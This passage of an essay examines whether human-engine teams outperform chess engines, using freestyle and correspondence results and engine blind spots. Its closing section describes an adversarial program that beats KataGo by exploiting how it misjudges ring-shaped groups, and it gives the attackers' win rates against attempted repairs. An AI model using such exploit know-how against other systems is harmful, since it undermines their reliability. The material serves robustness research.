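The results of any such study depend on the engine used to grade the moves. Stockfish 4 was stronger than the engines of 2005 to 2008, so agreement with it is some evidence of good play. But it rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move and ran on one processor thread, far less than the players had. Regan compares his method to a coarse net, which can still show where particles are denser even though most of them slip through. The method is reasonable for comparing large groups but much less helpful for judging a particular override. If a centaur found a better move that Stockfish missed in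 its 20 seconds, that move counts as an error. And a team that compared three engines and followed the majority would probably match a fourth engine more often, whether or not its members knew anything about chess.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, the management researchers Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) used results from conventional, centaur and engine tournaments to see which abilities mattered in each. They concluded that engines had substituted for traditional chess skill in centaur play, so strong players no longer had the advantage they have at the board, while new abilities in working with engines had become valuable. They offer this as suggestive evidence about competition between firms. The finding fits what happened to Dobrov, but it concerns which centaurs do best, and the skills that make some centaurs better than others may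 not make even the best ones stronger than an engine playing alone.

### When was the advantage last seen?

The best direct count comes from the 2014 Freestyle Battle on the InfinityChess server. Thirty invited players played each other once, with 90 minutes each plus 15 seconds a move. Before each round, players chose whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play automatically. After 18 of the 29 rounds, Nickel counted 96 games between centaurs and unattended engines, and the centaurs led 53½–42½.

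| Unattended engine | Games | Centaur wins | Draws | Centaur losses | Centaur score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Houdini | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| All | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

A score of 56 per cent corresponds to an advantage of about 40 rating points. It slightly overstates the centaurs' strength, because they had White in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65 per cent with White and 44 per cent with Black, so with equal colours they would have had about 54 per cent. The sample is also small. If the games were independent, the standard error is about three percentage points, so a score four to six percentage points above 50 could be luck, though it probably isn't all luck.

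The centaurs only broke even against Cryptic, a private engine that two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran on some of the most powerful hardware in the tournament. Their whole lead in the total came from games against the other engines.

Anson Williams and his helpers, playing as Intagrand, won the tournament with 20½ points from 29 games, a point ahead of Alvin Alcala, according to the table in The Week in Chess's *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). A centaur's win is not very informative, because 25 of the 30 entrants played always or mainly as centaurs. Juan Molina, a Spanish entrant who goes by Ozymandias, thought that blunders and missed games had distorted even the order of the leaders. He wrote in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* that once he allowed for them, there was no longer a big gap between the top two and third place.

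The lead had disappeared by the next large event with published figures, the Ultimate Challenge of 2017, which was also held on InfinityChess and offered $20,000 in prizes. An engine called Zor finished first. The best centaur, Roland del Rio, came third and complained that only the tie-break had put him there. In the forum discussion *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, Molina recalculated everyone's performance rating, leaving out forfeits and correcting for mouse slips and lost connections. He also checked who had played as a centaur, because the official database had several entrants wrong. By his figures, Zor performed at 2600 and del Rio at 2589, a difference of half a point over 20 games.

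His list also allows a rough comparison of the two groups. The entries he marks as centaur play scored 209½ points from 425 games, or 49.3 per cent. Two centaurs playing each other always share one point, so the shortfall comes entirely from games against engines. Two very weak centaurs account for all of it, and without them the figure is 50.6 per cent. (The tournament paired players with similar scores, which pushes everybody's percentage towards 50.) Preview coverage put freestylers at about a third of the field, yet they took four of the top six places among entries with at least 18 games. But the list shows no sign of an advantage for centaurs as a group, and even the best of them were only level with the best engine.

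The players drew different conclusions. Patrik Schoupal, one of those leading centaurs, wrote in Ozymandias's discussion *$20,000 ICUC* that engines could now draw a game on their own and that a person could no longer suggest anything the engines hadn't already found. He thought he might stop playing. Another entrant, Jef Kaan, was more hopeful earlier in the discussion, writing that Stockfish still had some positional flaws and that at critical moments he could compare other engines' evaluations and choose an aggressive move that fitted his intuition. Molina agreed that a centaur played better than an engine, but called the difference "negligible" and said the choice had become one of style.

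The last measured centaur lead therefore dates from early 2014. Alcala won a smaller freestyle championship in 2015, but we can't judge from one centaur's victory how centaurs as a group compared with engines. The writer Gwern judged that the centaur era in chess had lasted "barely a decade", in a comment that avturchin (2018) reposted in *Gwern about centaurs*. That is about right if we count from ZackS in 2005 to the Freestyle Battle in 2014.

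### Where did the advantage come from?

Nobody in these events tested the same engine, on the same computer and with the same openings, both with and without a person. So a centaur's extra points could have come from the person, the engine, the computer or the openings.

Hardware helped, but it can't be the whole explanation. ZackS won with three household PCs, while Hydra's machines were eliminated early. In 2014 the participants usually ran two computers for analysis, and Nickel lists extra machines among a centaur's possible advantages. An unattended engine also has advantages, because it loses no time to an operator and can think during all of the opponent's time.

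Having several engines was probably worth more. Nickel describes a game from 2014 in which Erdogan Günes, playing Black, trusted his engines and exchanged into a drawn ending. A queen check would have won, but several engines evaluated it as a draw. In later tests on one computer, Stockfish took three minutes to rank the check first, and Houdini took 80 minutes to show even a slight advantage for Black. Günes's opponent had noticed the move during the game because another engine, Komodo, was analysing it. A person with all three programs open could have found the win by paying attention to the one whose analysis differed, without overriding the machines.

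Of the 24 centaur wins over engines in 2014, 20 came with White, which suggests that openings mattered. Nickel concluded that the centaurs' advantage lay mainly in exploiting a good opening and almost vanished without one. An unattended engine plays its first moves from a stored opening book, so a person can study its earlier games and prepare a trap. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* recounts how Alcala did this against an engine whose French Defence another player had just beaten. By 2017 openings were producing fewer wins too. Thomas Zipproth, who makes an opening book, wrote in the *$20,000 ICUC* discussion that most wins in the Ultimate Challenge came from book errors or from games against the few weak entrants.

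All of this looks more impressive than it was because people mostly notice the winners. Cramton and Stephen became famous, while hardly anybody remembers the centaurs who finished below the engines. In 2017, two of the three worst performances over a long run of games were by centaurs. A group whose results vary widely will have members near the top of the table even if its average is no better than that of other groups. The same caution applies to Regan's list of the top 100.

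Tyler Cowen, the economist who did much to make freestyle known outside chess, has changed his account of what the humans were doing. His book *Average Is Over* (2013) used teams of people and machines to illustrate future work, and Gwern later accused him and Kasparov of encouraging complacency. But in 2013 Cowen was already among those who doubted that the teams still had much advantage over engines alone. In *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers*, a 2024 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he wrote that the human's role had usually been to choose which program to follow when programs disagreed, rather than to add chess judgement. Engines had for years been too strong for a person choosing between them to make sense, he wrote, but programs can now make such choices themselves.

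That is a little too narrow for the best players. ZackS chose some candidate moves from their own experience, and on move 23 against Dobrov they went against nearly every engine they had. But it agrees fairly well with Nickel's list of six ways a person could help an engine in 2014: managing the clock, analysing critical lines more deeply, choosing how many variations the engine shows, comparing programs, choosing between moves of equal value, and applying knowledge of chess structures. Only the last would normally require a player to reject the engine's move.

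## What does correspondence chess show now?

The freestyle results end in 2017, and engines have improved a lot since. Correspondence chess offers newer evidence. Its players use engines in official competition, with days for each move, and their world championship began before computers could play well. Today they mostly draw, and in the championship final that ended in 2025, nobody won a game on the board.

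### What the players do

The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) runs the championship on its own server. Under rules that took effect in January 2026, players "must decide their own moves", but they may first consult engines, books, databases, endgame tablebases and any other publicly available source (ICCF, 2026). They may not discuss an unfinished game with another person, except within their team in a team event. Every rated event must allow computers.

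So every entrant is formally a centaur, though the rules can't guarantee that the human contributes much. A player who always enters the engine's first choice has arguably decided to do so, and the moves alone could hardly prove otherwise.

The standard time limit is 50 days for every ten moves. After 20 days on a single move, each further day counts double. A championship final normally has 17 players, who each play the other 16 at the same time, so a final takes two years or more.

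Jon Edwards, the American who won the 32nd championship, describes the tools in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. Before a game starts, a player can look up almost everything the opponent has played. One online database gives engine evaluations for opening moves, and two commercial services record the analysis and moves of their many users. In the middlegame, players search for earlier games with the same pawn structure, and in the endgame they use tablebases. The main engines are Stockfish and Leela, which also uses a neural network. Most of this work is finding lines for the engine to analyse, and a player can do all of it without ever overriding the engine.

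Edwards (2023), in *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, does argue for a human choice when a deep search gives several moves nearly the same evaluation: "humans would be daft to accept arbitrarily the top choice". He would rather study every grandmaster game with that structure and follow a human plan. The engine's evaluation of the move he chooses is then almost as high as that of its top choice. If other leading players work the same way, most of their overrides are similarly small.

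### The last three finals

Edwards won the 32nd final, played from June 2020 to October 2022, on tie-break with two wins and 14 draws. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one win came from an obvious blunder that must have been a mistake in entering the move. The other was against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. The Spectator found just one ordinary decisive result in the other 120 games: Sergey Osipov gave up a rook for a bishop and beat Thomas Schwetlick.

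A count posted on Chess.com, *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, differs slightly. It has 119 draws and 17 decisive games out of 136, and one player lost 13 of the 17. Without his games, four of the remaining 120 were decisive. One of the four would be Edwards's clerical win and another Osipov's. The other two were presumably slips or forfeits as well, if the Spectator's description is right.

The 33rd final ran from November 2022 to August 2025. Gian-Maria Tani, the official in charge of title tournaments, calls its outcome "perhaps paradoxical" in his *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025). There were 126 draws and ten wins, and all ten wins were forfeits after the sudden death of the former champion Aleksandr Dronov. He had drawn his other six games before he died in December 2023 (*Aleksandr Dronov*, Chessgames.com). The ten opponents who won by forfeit scored 8½ out of 16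 and shared the title. The six who had already drawn with him finished on 8 and so missed the title.

(Since January 2026, the unfinished games of a player who dies normally go to adjudication. Under that rule, the 33rd final might have ended without a single win.)

The 34th final began in December 2024 with 15 players, because the ICCF could not find 17 who had qualified and were willing to play. In *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, Tani (2026) told that year's congress that 54 per cent of the games had finished by 23 August 2026, "unfortunately all in draws". That is about 57 of the 105 games. Draws may be slightly overrepresented among the finished games, since players can quickly agree a draw in a level position, while trying to win takes longer.

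### How winning became so hard

Hans Berliner won the 5th correspondence world championship, in the 1960s, with 12 more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field. The winning margin has since shrunk, as shown by the crosstables in ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final* and the standings in *27th Correspondence World Championship Tournament*.

| Final | Winner | Winner's wins minus losses |
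|---|---|---|
| 5th (1965–68) | Berliner | 12 |
| 22nd (from 2007) | Dronov | 7 |
| 24th (from 2009) | Šemrl | 6 |
| 27th (from 2011) | Dronov | 3 |
| 29th (2015–18) | Dronov | 3 |
| 32nd (2020–22) | Edwards | 2 |
| 33rd (2022–25) | Ten players | 1 |

Edwards writes that in the 1990s correspondence players relied mainly on printed sources, and the engines they could buy were too weak to matter much. Later he could still win by doing more research than his opponents. He gives two examples in which, before the game, he prepared a new opening move that engines of the time underrated. He says this period ended when strong neural-network engines arrived, about two years before he wrote in 2023. By then most players could afford powerful computers and huge databases, and strong events regularly finished without a single win.

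The table suggests that neural networks completed a decline in decisive games that had begun much earlier. At least five players drew all 16 of their games in the 27th final. When Stockfish still used a hand-written evaluation, *Correspondence Chess* (Nickel, 2015) put the proportion of draws in the top tournaments at 80 to 90 per cent. Ten years later, *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) gave a figure of around 98 per cent for many tournaments.

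In an interview with Carter (2023), *GM Jon Edwards 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, Edwards said that it was still possible to win because computers "remain miserable planners" when the pawn structure is fixed. He cited his long manoeuvre against Osipov as a demonstration, but that game was a draw. It may show that Edwards could see further than the engines in such a position, but not that this wins games against an opponent who also has engines.

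### What the draws can tell us

One explanation for all these draws is that the people add nothing. Each game is then in effect Stockfish against Stockfish, and engines of equal strength usually draw from a normal starting position. Another explanation is that the people do improve the moves, but their opponents already play well enough to draw. Players and programmers generally believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, although nobody has proved it. *The future of chess* (2023), an account of a symposium at the ICCF congress in Amsterdam, still lists the question as open. If chess is a draw, no improvement can beat an opponent who never makes a losing mistake.

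The draws are also consistent with overrides doing slight harm. A side can usually make several second-best moves before a drawn position becomes a lost one. If each override worsens a player's position by a fifth of a pawn, and the position stays drawn until the player is a full pawn worse off, an occasional override won't change the result. An occasional good override is just as hard to detect. The results show only that any bad overrides in the 33rd final were not bad enough to lose.

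The absence of losses in those 126 games is some evidence that experts don't often replace the engine's moves with serious mistakes. But they may hardly ever override the engine, or may first test their ideas on it so thoroughly that its top choice changes to match theirs.

Most of the decisive results in these two finals came from forfeits, a death and at least one clerical error. An automatic system would have avoided some of those losses, so having a person involved did hurt results. But those losses don't show whether the person's chess judgement was any good, which is what matters for overrides.

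Even a real difference in skill would be very hard to detect at this rate of draws. If 98 per cent of games are drawn and the better player wins all the others, that player scores 51 per cent, which corresponds to a rating advantage of about 7 points. It would take about 300 games to produce six decisive results. Winning all six would be fairly good evidence of an advantage, since an equal player would have a 1 in 64 chance of doing so. But a finalist plays 16 games per final, so 300 games would take nearly 19 finals.

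Draws also distort the ratings. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score 0.76 points per game on average, so every draw lowers their rating. If everybody draws, the ratings move closer together whether or not the players' abilities do. In *Develop a Bespoke Rating System for ICCF*, a proposal to the 2021 congress, Lockwood (2021) agreed with other members that the existing system was no longer fit for purpose.

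The finals also have no engine-alone score, so we can't calculate synergy. An unattended engine would have been joint world champion in the 33rd final if it had drawn every game it finished and its game against Dronov had still been unfinished when he died. We don't know whether an engine would have drawn all those games against opponents who had two years to study it for weaknesses in its opening play.

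### Can new rules separate the players?

One approach is to keep the rules of play but score some draws higher than others. In 2015 Nickel suggested giving three quarters of a point to a player who stalemates the opponent or finishes a piece up against a bare king, and polled readers on the idea in *How many points should you get for a draw?* (Nickel). A 13-player tournament that began in November 2025 is testing a more elaborate tie-break system by the retired physicist Venceslav Rutar. A win counts 5–0, a draw with a material advantage 3–1 and an equal draw 2–2. One reader of Nickel's announcement objected that extra material doesn't always mean better winning chances, and that players would stop making sacrifices.

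Rutar's system has another drawback for studying overrides. An engine that plays for a win or a draw does not favour a draw with an extra knight over any other draw. A person could then improve the score by steering towards extra material, without being better than the engine at judging who is ahead. A good result might only reflect the person's knowledge of scoring rules that the engine does not take into account.

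Unbalanced openings are more promising. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a long-running competition between engines, already uses them to get decisive games. Tansel Turgut, one of the ten champions of 2025, and Gareth Yeo proposed using them in correspondence play too, and TCEC supplied the openings. One player tries to win from a better position while the other tries to hold a worse one. According to *Exciting New ICCF & TCEC Collaboration* (Bokar, 2025), the trial is unrated, but the ICCF hopes eventually to use the format for title norms, the results that count towards a title.

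The trial started on 1 September 2025 with two sections of seven players, most of them rated above 2500. ICCF's *Unbalanced Openings Test Tournament 1 Section B* (2025) lists 42 games, two for each pair of players, and none had finished when the page was saved that November. Harvey Williamson, a player in that section, wrote in the forum discussion *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025) that it was nice to be in a tournament where "99% of the games will not be draws". He may have meant that nearly all the games would be decisive, or only that fewer than 99 per cent would be draws.

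If nearly all games were decisive, the format would separate the players no better than ordinary chess does. Suppose two players take each side of the same opening once. If White always wins, they finish 1–1, the same score as two draws. If Black never wins, a player can come out ahead only by winning with White and drawing with Black. For two equal players whose games are independent, the chance that one of them does this is 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that White wins.

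| White's chance of winning | Chance that a two-game match has a winner |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 36% | 46% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 99% | 2% |

White won about 36 per cent of the engine games in Pohl's tests, which also started from openings chosen to reduce draws. Between equal players, these wins would be luck. But a small difference in skill has the most effect in the middle of the range, because many games there are close to the line between a win and a draw. A person who understood some positions better than the engine could win games there that would otherwise be drawn.

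Chess960, also called Fischer random chess, instead shuffles the pieces' starting positions, which removes most of the opening theory that players can look up. Nickel thought that centaurs owed most of their 2014 advantage to good openings, so an advantage that survived in Chess960 would more likely come from something else.

The one recent final provides little evidence. Iurii Koshmak won the federation's Chess960 World Cup in June 2026 with 7½ points from 12 games, and the next three players scored 7, 6½ and 6½. His 62.5 per cent looks much more decisive than Edwards's 56 per cent, but according to the final report (ICCF, 2026), several players forfeited games on time in both the preliminaries and the final, which "significantly disturbed" the results. The scores alone don't show how many of Koshmak's points came from better chess. The ICCF rules for 2026 introduced a separate Chess960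 world championship, which may provide better evidence.

### The missing test

Testing whether people still add anything would require entering an engine that plays without human help. It would need the same hardware, engine version, opening files and time as the other entrants, and it would submit its top-ranked move automatically. The requirement that players decide their own moves appears to prohibit this in ordinary ICCF events, but the federation could allow it in an unrated trial like the one for unbalanced openings.

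Comparing correspondence players with an unattended engine would measure everything the person adds. Testing the overrides separately requires another entrant, a "steered engine", whose operator chooses what to analyse but has to play the engine's final recommendation.

| Entrant | Who chooses the lines to analyse | Who chooses the move |
|---|---|---|
| Unattended engine | Engine | Engine |
| Steered engine | Person | Engine |
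| Full centaur | Person | Person |

If the steered engine outscores the unattended one, the person's help with the analysis improves the results. If the full centaur then does worse than the steered engine, the overrides are harmful. The organisers would have to assign players to the two roles at random, or have each player take both roles in different games, because otherwise the better analysts might all end up in one group.

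The test should start from unbalanced openings, with each pair of entrants playing both sides. From the normal starting position, all three kinds of entrant might draw, and the organisers would learn very little in two years.

They would also need enough games. Suppose that full centaurs play steered engines and 60 per cent of the games are drawn. If the centaurs' true score is 55 per cent, they would need about 160 games for their lead over 50 per cent to reach twice the standard error, slightly more than the 136 games in a normal championship final. At a true score of 52 per cent, they would need about 1,000 games, or more than seven finals.

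An easier version could start from real overrides. Players would save the engine's recommendation whenever they chose a different move, and testers would later have engines play many games from the positions after the recommended move and after the override. This would quickly expose tactical mistakes. It would be less fair to long plans, because the engine might abandon the plan on the next move, so the player would have to keep playing after those overrides.

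## Which chess positions have people judged better than engines?

The results of freestyle and correspondence chess don't isolate the effect of overrides from everything else the players do. Individual positions can sometimes show that a person understood something an engine missed. But an engine that misjudges a position may still choose a good move, and then the person has no reason to override it.

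### Fortresses and blockades

A fortress is a defensive set-up that the side with more material cannot break down. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, used a simple one to test chess programs. White has a bishop and three pawns against three pawns, and the pawns block each other completely. The bishop moves only on light squares, so it can never attack Black's pawns, which all stand on dark squares, or Black's king, which moves back and forth between two dark squares. If the white king takes those two squares away, Black may have no legal move, which is stalemate and also a draw. In another version White has nine bishops, all on light squares, and the position is still a draw.

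An engine misjudges this position because it relies on evaluations of the positions its search reaches. White still has the extra bishop at the end of every line, so the engine reports a large advantage for White. To prove the draw, it would have to search fifty moves ahead, to the point where the fifty-move rule ends the game, and White can shuffle the pieces in an enormous number of ways before then. A person can see the draw without that search by noticing that the bishop has nothing to attack.

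People can be fooled by fortresses too. In a 1970 game between A. Petrosian and Hazai, Black was losing and offered his queen. White took it, Black sealed the position with pawns, and White's queen could not get through. White could have won by ignoring the offer and going after a pawn.

Zahavy and colleagues recount how Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, the top engine of 2008, by closing the position and offering sacrifices until Rybka pressed too hard for a win. An engine with a positive evaluation avoids a draw, and in a blocked position the only way to avoid one may be to open the position to its own disadvantage.

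Engines were still losing points through this mistake in the 2020s. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes an engine championship game in which Leela built a fortress in a lost position and drew against Stockfish. Leela was using a network that the paper's authors had trained. Stockfish evaluated one position from the game at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, which would take about six hours at the speed Pohl measured on one thread of a laptop. Its evaluation stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves, and the paper equates +3 with a winning probability of over 99 per cent. The error affected the result, since Stockfish failed to win a winning position, but it was another engine that exploited it.

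### Penrose's puzzle and a team of AlphaZeros

The physicist Roger Penrose, who argues that human thinking is not entirely algorithmic, proposed a chess puzzle to explore how brains differ from computers. White has a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. The blocked pawns shut in Black's queen and rooks at the edge of the board, and the bishops all move on dark squares. White's king and pawns stand on light squares, so White can draw by moving the king from one light square to another for the rest of the game. White can also capture a rook, which loses because it opens the position. (Each side starts with one dark-squared bishop, so two of Black's must be promoted pawns, and the position would hardly arise in a real game.)

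Zahavy and colleagues collected 53 such positions, consisting of Penrose's puzzles, variations on them, and other fortresses and blocked positions. A program had to evaluate each position as a win, draw or loss. It got credit if its evaluation after searching was close enough to the correct value, regardless of the move it would have played.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a varied team of programs would do better than one. They trained ten versions of AlphaZero, called players, within a single neural network. They trained one player only to win. They also rewarded the other nine for putting their pieces on different squares from their most similar teammate, and this reward stopped once the players were different enough. Each player searched every puzzle separately, and a fixed rule then chose one player based on the values and uncertainty in its search.

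The table gives the percentage of the 53 positions that each program evaluated correctly. Crystal is derived from Stockfish, with added code for detecting fortresses. Stockfish and Crystal had two minutes in the shorter test and 20 minutes in the longer one. AlphaZero and the team searched for roughly equivalent times.

| Program | Shorter search | Longer search |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30% | 32% |
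| Stockfish 15 | 42% | 57% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 54% | 58% |
| AlphaZero alone | 41% | 45% |
| AlphaZero team, player chosen by the rule | 42% | 50% |
| AlphaZero team, at least one player right | 43% | 55% |

With ten times as much search, Stockfish 15 got 30 of the 53 positions right, up from about 22. Crystal got almost as many right in two minutes as Stockfish 15 did in 20, so Crystal's few specialised rules helped nearly as much as the extra time. These results don't show how often engines err in ordinary chess, because people picked or composed the positions to trick computers. Zahavy and colleagues write that humans can solve most such puzzles, but they give no human score for this set.

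The errors also don't depend on material in any simple way. Zahavy and colleagues tried variations of Penrose's puzzle on a web version of Stockfish, which is weaker than the full program. It correctly evaluated the position as a draw when Black had one bishop, but not when Black had two. It was also correct when Black had one bishop and three extra pawns, which together are worth about as much as two bishops.

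The team of ten players got two or three more of the 53 positions right than AlphaZero alone, but choosing among the players didn't help. In the longer test, the player trained only to win got 50.3 per cent right by itself, while the team's choice got 49.7 per cent. At least one player was right in 55 per cent of positions, so the selection rule sometimes chose a wrong player over a correct one. Variety helped more in matches against AlphaZero, played from unbalanced openings at about a tenth of a second per move. The best single player was about 30 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero in these matches, and choosing a player for each opening based on its results in other games raised the advantage to 50.

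If another machine can correct an engine's blind spot, a person with both programs no longer has to understand the position and only has to choose between them. Cowen's post on Marginal Revolution cites the team of AlphaZero players as evidence that programs now make that choice too. The evidence is weaker for Penrose's puzzle, where a single copy of Stockfish 15 beat the whole team and the rule for choosing a player added nothing. A person who could tell which player was right would have improved the score by up to five percentage points, but someone who can recognise a fortress has little need for the team.

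Training on these positions worked much better than variety. A quickly trained AlphaZero evaluated only 4 per cent of the set correctly. When half of its practice games began from the puzzle positions, without the solutions, it reached 96 per cent. So a computer can learn to evaluate these puzzles, which counts against Penrose's use of them. But the training helped only with closely similar positions. A program trained on 36 of the positions got 15 of the other 17 right when the positions were split at random, but only two when the 17 were Penrose's original puzzle and its variations.

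In a study summarised by Zahavy and colleagues, the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson found that Leela missed the right move in many fortress positions because it spent too little of its search on that move. In others it found the move but evaluated the position incorrectly. Making it consider several top moves, and leading it through the stages of the solution, improved the results. Both methods help the engine with its analysis but leave it to choose the move.

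All these tests used engines that are now several versions old. *PAWN* (2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3692, against 2747 for the first Stockfish. Leela has gained more than 100 points from a newer type of network, according to *Chessformer* (2026), and has beaten Stockfish in the final of a TCEC cup. But ratings mostly reflect ordinary positions, so an engine can gain hundreds of points and still misjudge a rare type. We don't know how Stockfish 19 would do on the 53 positions. The drawn game against Stockfish is encouraging for Leela's newer networks, but it is only one game.

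### Plans and combinations beyond the horizon

More search does remove most tactical errors. Another of Zahavy and colleagues' test sets contains 560 Lichess puzzles that Stockfish 15 had failed in a search of only about 10,000 positions. With two minutes a move on 16 processor threads it solved 99.0 per cent of them, and with 20 minutes 99.9 per cent. (Stockfish had also verified the solutions, so the set excludes anything that Stockfish never solves.)

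In a 2004 world championship game, Peter Leko refuted Kramnik's computer-prepared line with a mating attack. In the account that Zahavy and colleagues quote, Leko had let his own engine calculate more deeply. So a longer search may have corrected a shorter one in this game, which people cite as an example of a human correcting a machine. Today's engines find the attack easily.

Engines take longer to solve some combinations because the defender can delay them. In one mating puzzle, Black has many moves that postpone mate without preventing it. A person can see that none of them helps, but an engine has to search through them, and each delay pushes the mate closer to the limit of its search depth.

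Jon Edwards's win against Evgeny Lobanov in 2017 depended on a combination of this kind. On move 12, Edwards moved a bishop to a square that engines and strong players had rejected because Black could apparently trap a knight within a few moves. But at the end of that line, White could sacrifice the bishop next to Black's king and force a win. Edwards (2023), in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, writes that the engine kept rejecting the move for days. It confirmed the win only when he started it from the position after the sacrifice and let it search very deeply. He suspects that engines neglect lines that look completely lost early on, which would fit the way selective search works.

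Edwards had an unusual advantage here because he had written a long book about this type of bishop sacrifice. Lobanov saw the problem too late, gave up the knight for two pawns instead, and lost. Edwards clearly contributed something, because a player who only ran an engine on move 12 would have missed the idea. But he prepared it before the game and confirmed the critical line with an engine, so he steered the engine well more than he overrode it. He describes a similar semi-final win against Trygve Hagen, in which he left his king uncastled and walked it to the queenside, where a rook and a pawn were already advancing. Engines also rated that plan highly, but only when he gave them much later positions.

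His win against Carlos Cruzado Duenas comes closer to a real override. The game followed a line from a 2014 opening book, which recommended castling on move 21 (21.0-0). According to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, engines of the time also preferred that move. It leads to an ending in which White is a pawn up and each side has a queen and a bishop, with the bishops on opposite colours. The engines counted the extra pawn but missed that Black can draw by blocking the dark squares, where White's bishop can't help.

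Edwards offered an exchange of rooks instead, with 21.Rb5. After the players traded queens, each side had a rook, a bishop and five pawns, but no black pawn stood in the way of White's pawn on b5. White's king went to the left edge of the board to support that pawn, then crossed to the other side and captured a pawn on move 66, 45 moves after 21.Rb5. Cruzado Duenas resigned on move 77. Edwards says the outcome was well beyond the engines' horizon but not beyond that of "a hard-working human".

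This is good evidence that he chose a better practical move than his engines did. It doesn't prove that 21.Rb5 wins by force, because Black might have defended better, and Edwards's paper includes no later engine check of either move. The engines also predated the switch to neural networks.

The game against Sergey Osipov, from the final that Edwards won, is his example from after that switch. The pawns were mostly locked, and Edwards wanted to force Black's b-pawn down the board to b3. He would then bring both rooks to the g-file and break through on that side. The first task was to make the pawn advance from b6 to b5, by placing a knight, a bishop and the queen on squares from which they could attack another pawn. Black had made his previous pawn move on move 33 and played the b-pawn on move 71. (Edwards gives the length of the manoeuvre as 37 moves in one account and 38 in another, which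 are Black's and White's counts.)

The pawn's advance had restarted the count under the fifty-move rule, which gave him another fifty moves. He believed he could force the pawn one square further, but only in more than fifty moves, so he tried a different plan. The game was drawn on move 119.

Edwards claims that no computer would find this manoeuvre. His evidence is that at almost every turn his engines gave more than ten moves the same evaluation, even after running for five days or more. This shows that the engines didn't rate his moves above the others, but an engine might still have played them. He also used the engines throughout to compare squares for the pieces and to confirm that the position he was aiming for was winning.

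His notes don't include a check by a later engine. In the forum discussion *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American*, jacksontomas reposted them and hoped the analysis would hold up. The poster also pointed out that Stockfish 15 quickly refutes analysis that people once spent dozens of hours on with older programs. The game file in the post includes an unnamed engine's evaluations for the first 72 moves. They stay within 0.41 of a pawn of zero, and the evaluation just after Black's pawn advance is +0.03.

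Either the engine missed real progress or there was none. The result fits the engine's evaluation but doesn't show which is true. A plan that takes more moves than the rules allow doesn't win the game, so an engine that evaluates the position as nearly level is right, even if it didn't find the plan.

### Zugzwang

In zugzwang, a player would be safe if they could pass, but every legal move makes their position worse. Engines can misjudge these positions because of a common shortcut called null-move pruning. Before searching a position in full, the program lets the side to move pass and runs a shallower search. If that side still stands well, the program skips the full search, on the assumption that some real move must be at least as good as passing. This assumption is false in zugzwang, so the program treats a lost position as safe for the defender and may miss the attacker's winning line.

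Programmers have known about the problem for decades. Zugzwang is most common when few pieces are left, so programmers usually turn the shortcut off when a side has only its king and pawns. Many programs also confirm the result with a second search in which neither side passes. Tablebases remove the problem in endings with seven or fewer pieces.

A 1916 composition by Troitsky has eight pieces, one more than complete endgame tablebases cover. White has a king and five dark-squared bishops against a king and pawn. The bishops can't give mate by themselves because they can't attack light squares. White has to drive the black king into a corner and use a series of zugzwangs to force the pawn down the board until it blocks the king's escape. Zahavy and colleagues report that engines miss this mating sequence, but they don't say whether the cause is null-move pruning or the length of the solution.

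The composition belongs to a set of 15 especially hard puzzles, mostly about building fortresses or finding unusual mates. Stockfish 15 solved 47 per cent in the shorter test and 51 per cent in the longer one. Crystal, which also prunes less aggressively than Stockfish, solved 52 and 53 per cent. Less pruning may have helped when time was short, though Crystal's fortress code could also explain the difference. A person who remembers the Troitsky solution can find it before an engine does, but knowing one composed position is weak evidence of what happens in games.

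### A weakness in Go

The clearest case of people beating a superhuman program comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This program won 97 per cent of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, but it generally plays so badly that amateurs beat it.

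The attacker makes a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo's network misjudges how safe a ring-shaped group is, and by the time its search finds the danger, the group is lost.

An expert Go player who co-wrote the paper learned the method and used it without a computer's help. He beat the programs KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched 100,000 positions a move, a setting at which top professionals normally lose. He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server.

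Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first, which KataGo's developer had already made, added ring positions to the program's training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the defender trained against them. For the third, they built a new program with a different type of neural network, in case the old type was causing the weakness. The table shows how often their newly trained ring attackers won when the repaired programs searched 65,536 positions a move. They estimate that KataGo is superhuman at 64 positions a move, while the program with the different type of network reaches the level of top human players at 32,768.

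| Repair | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Different type of network | 78% |

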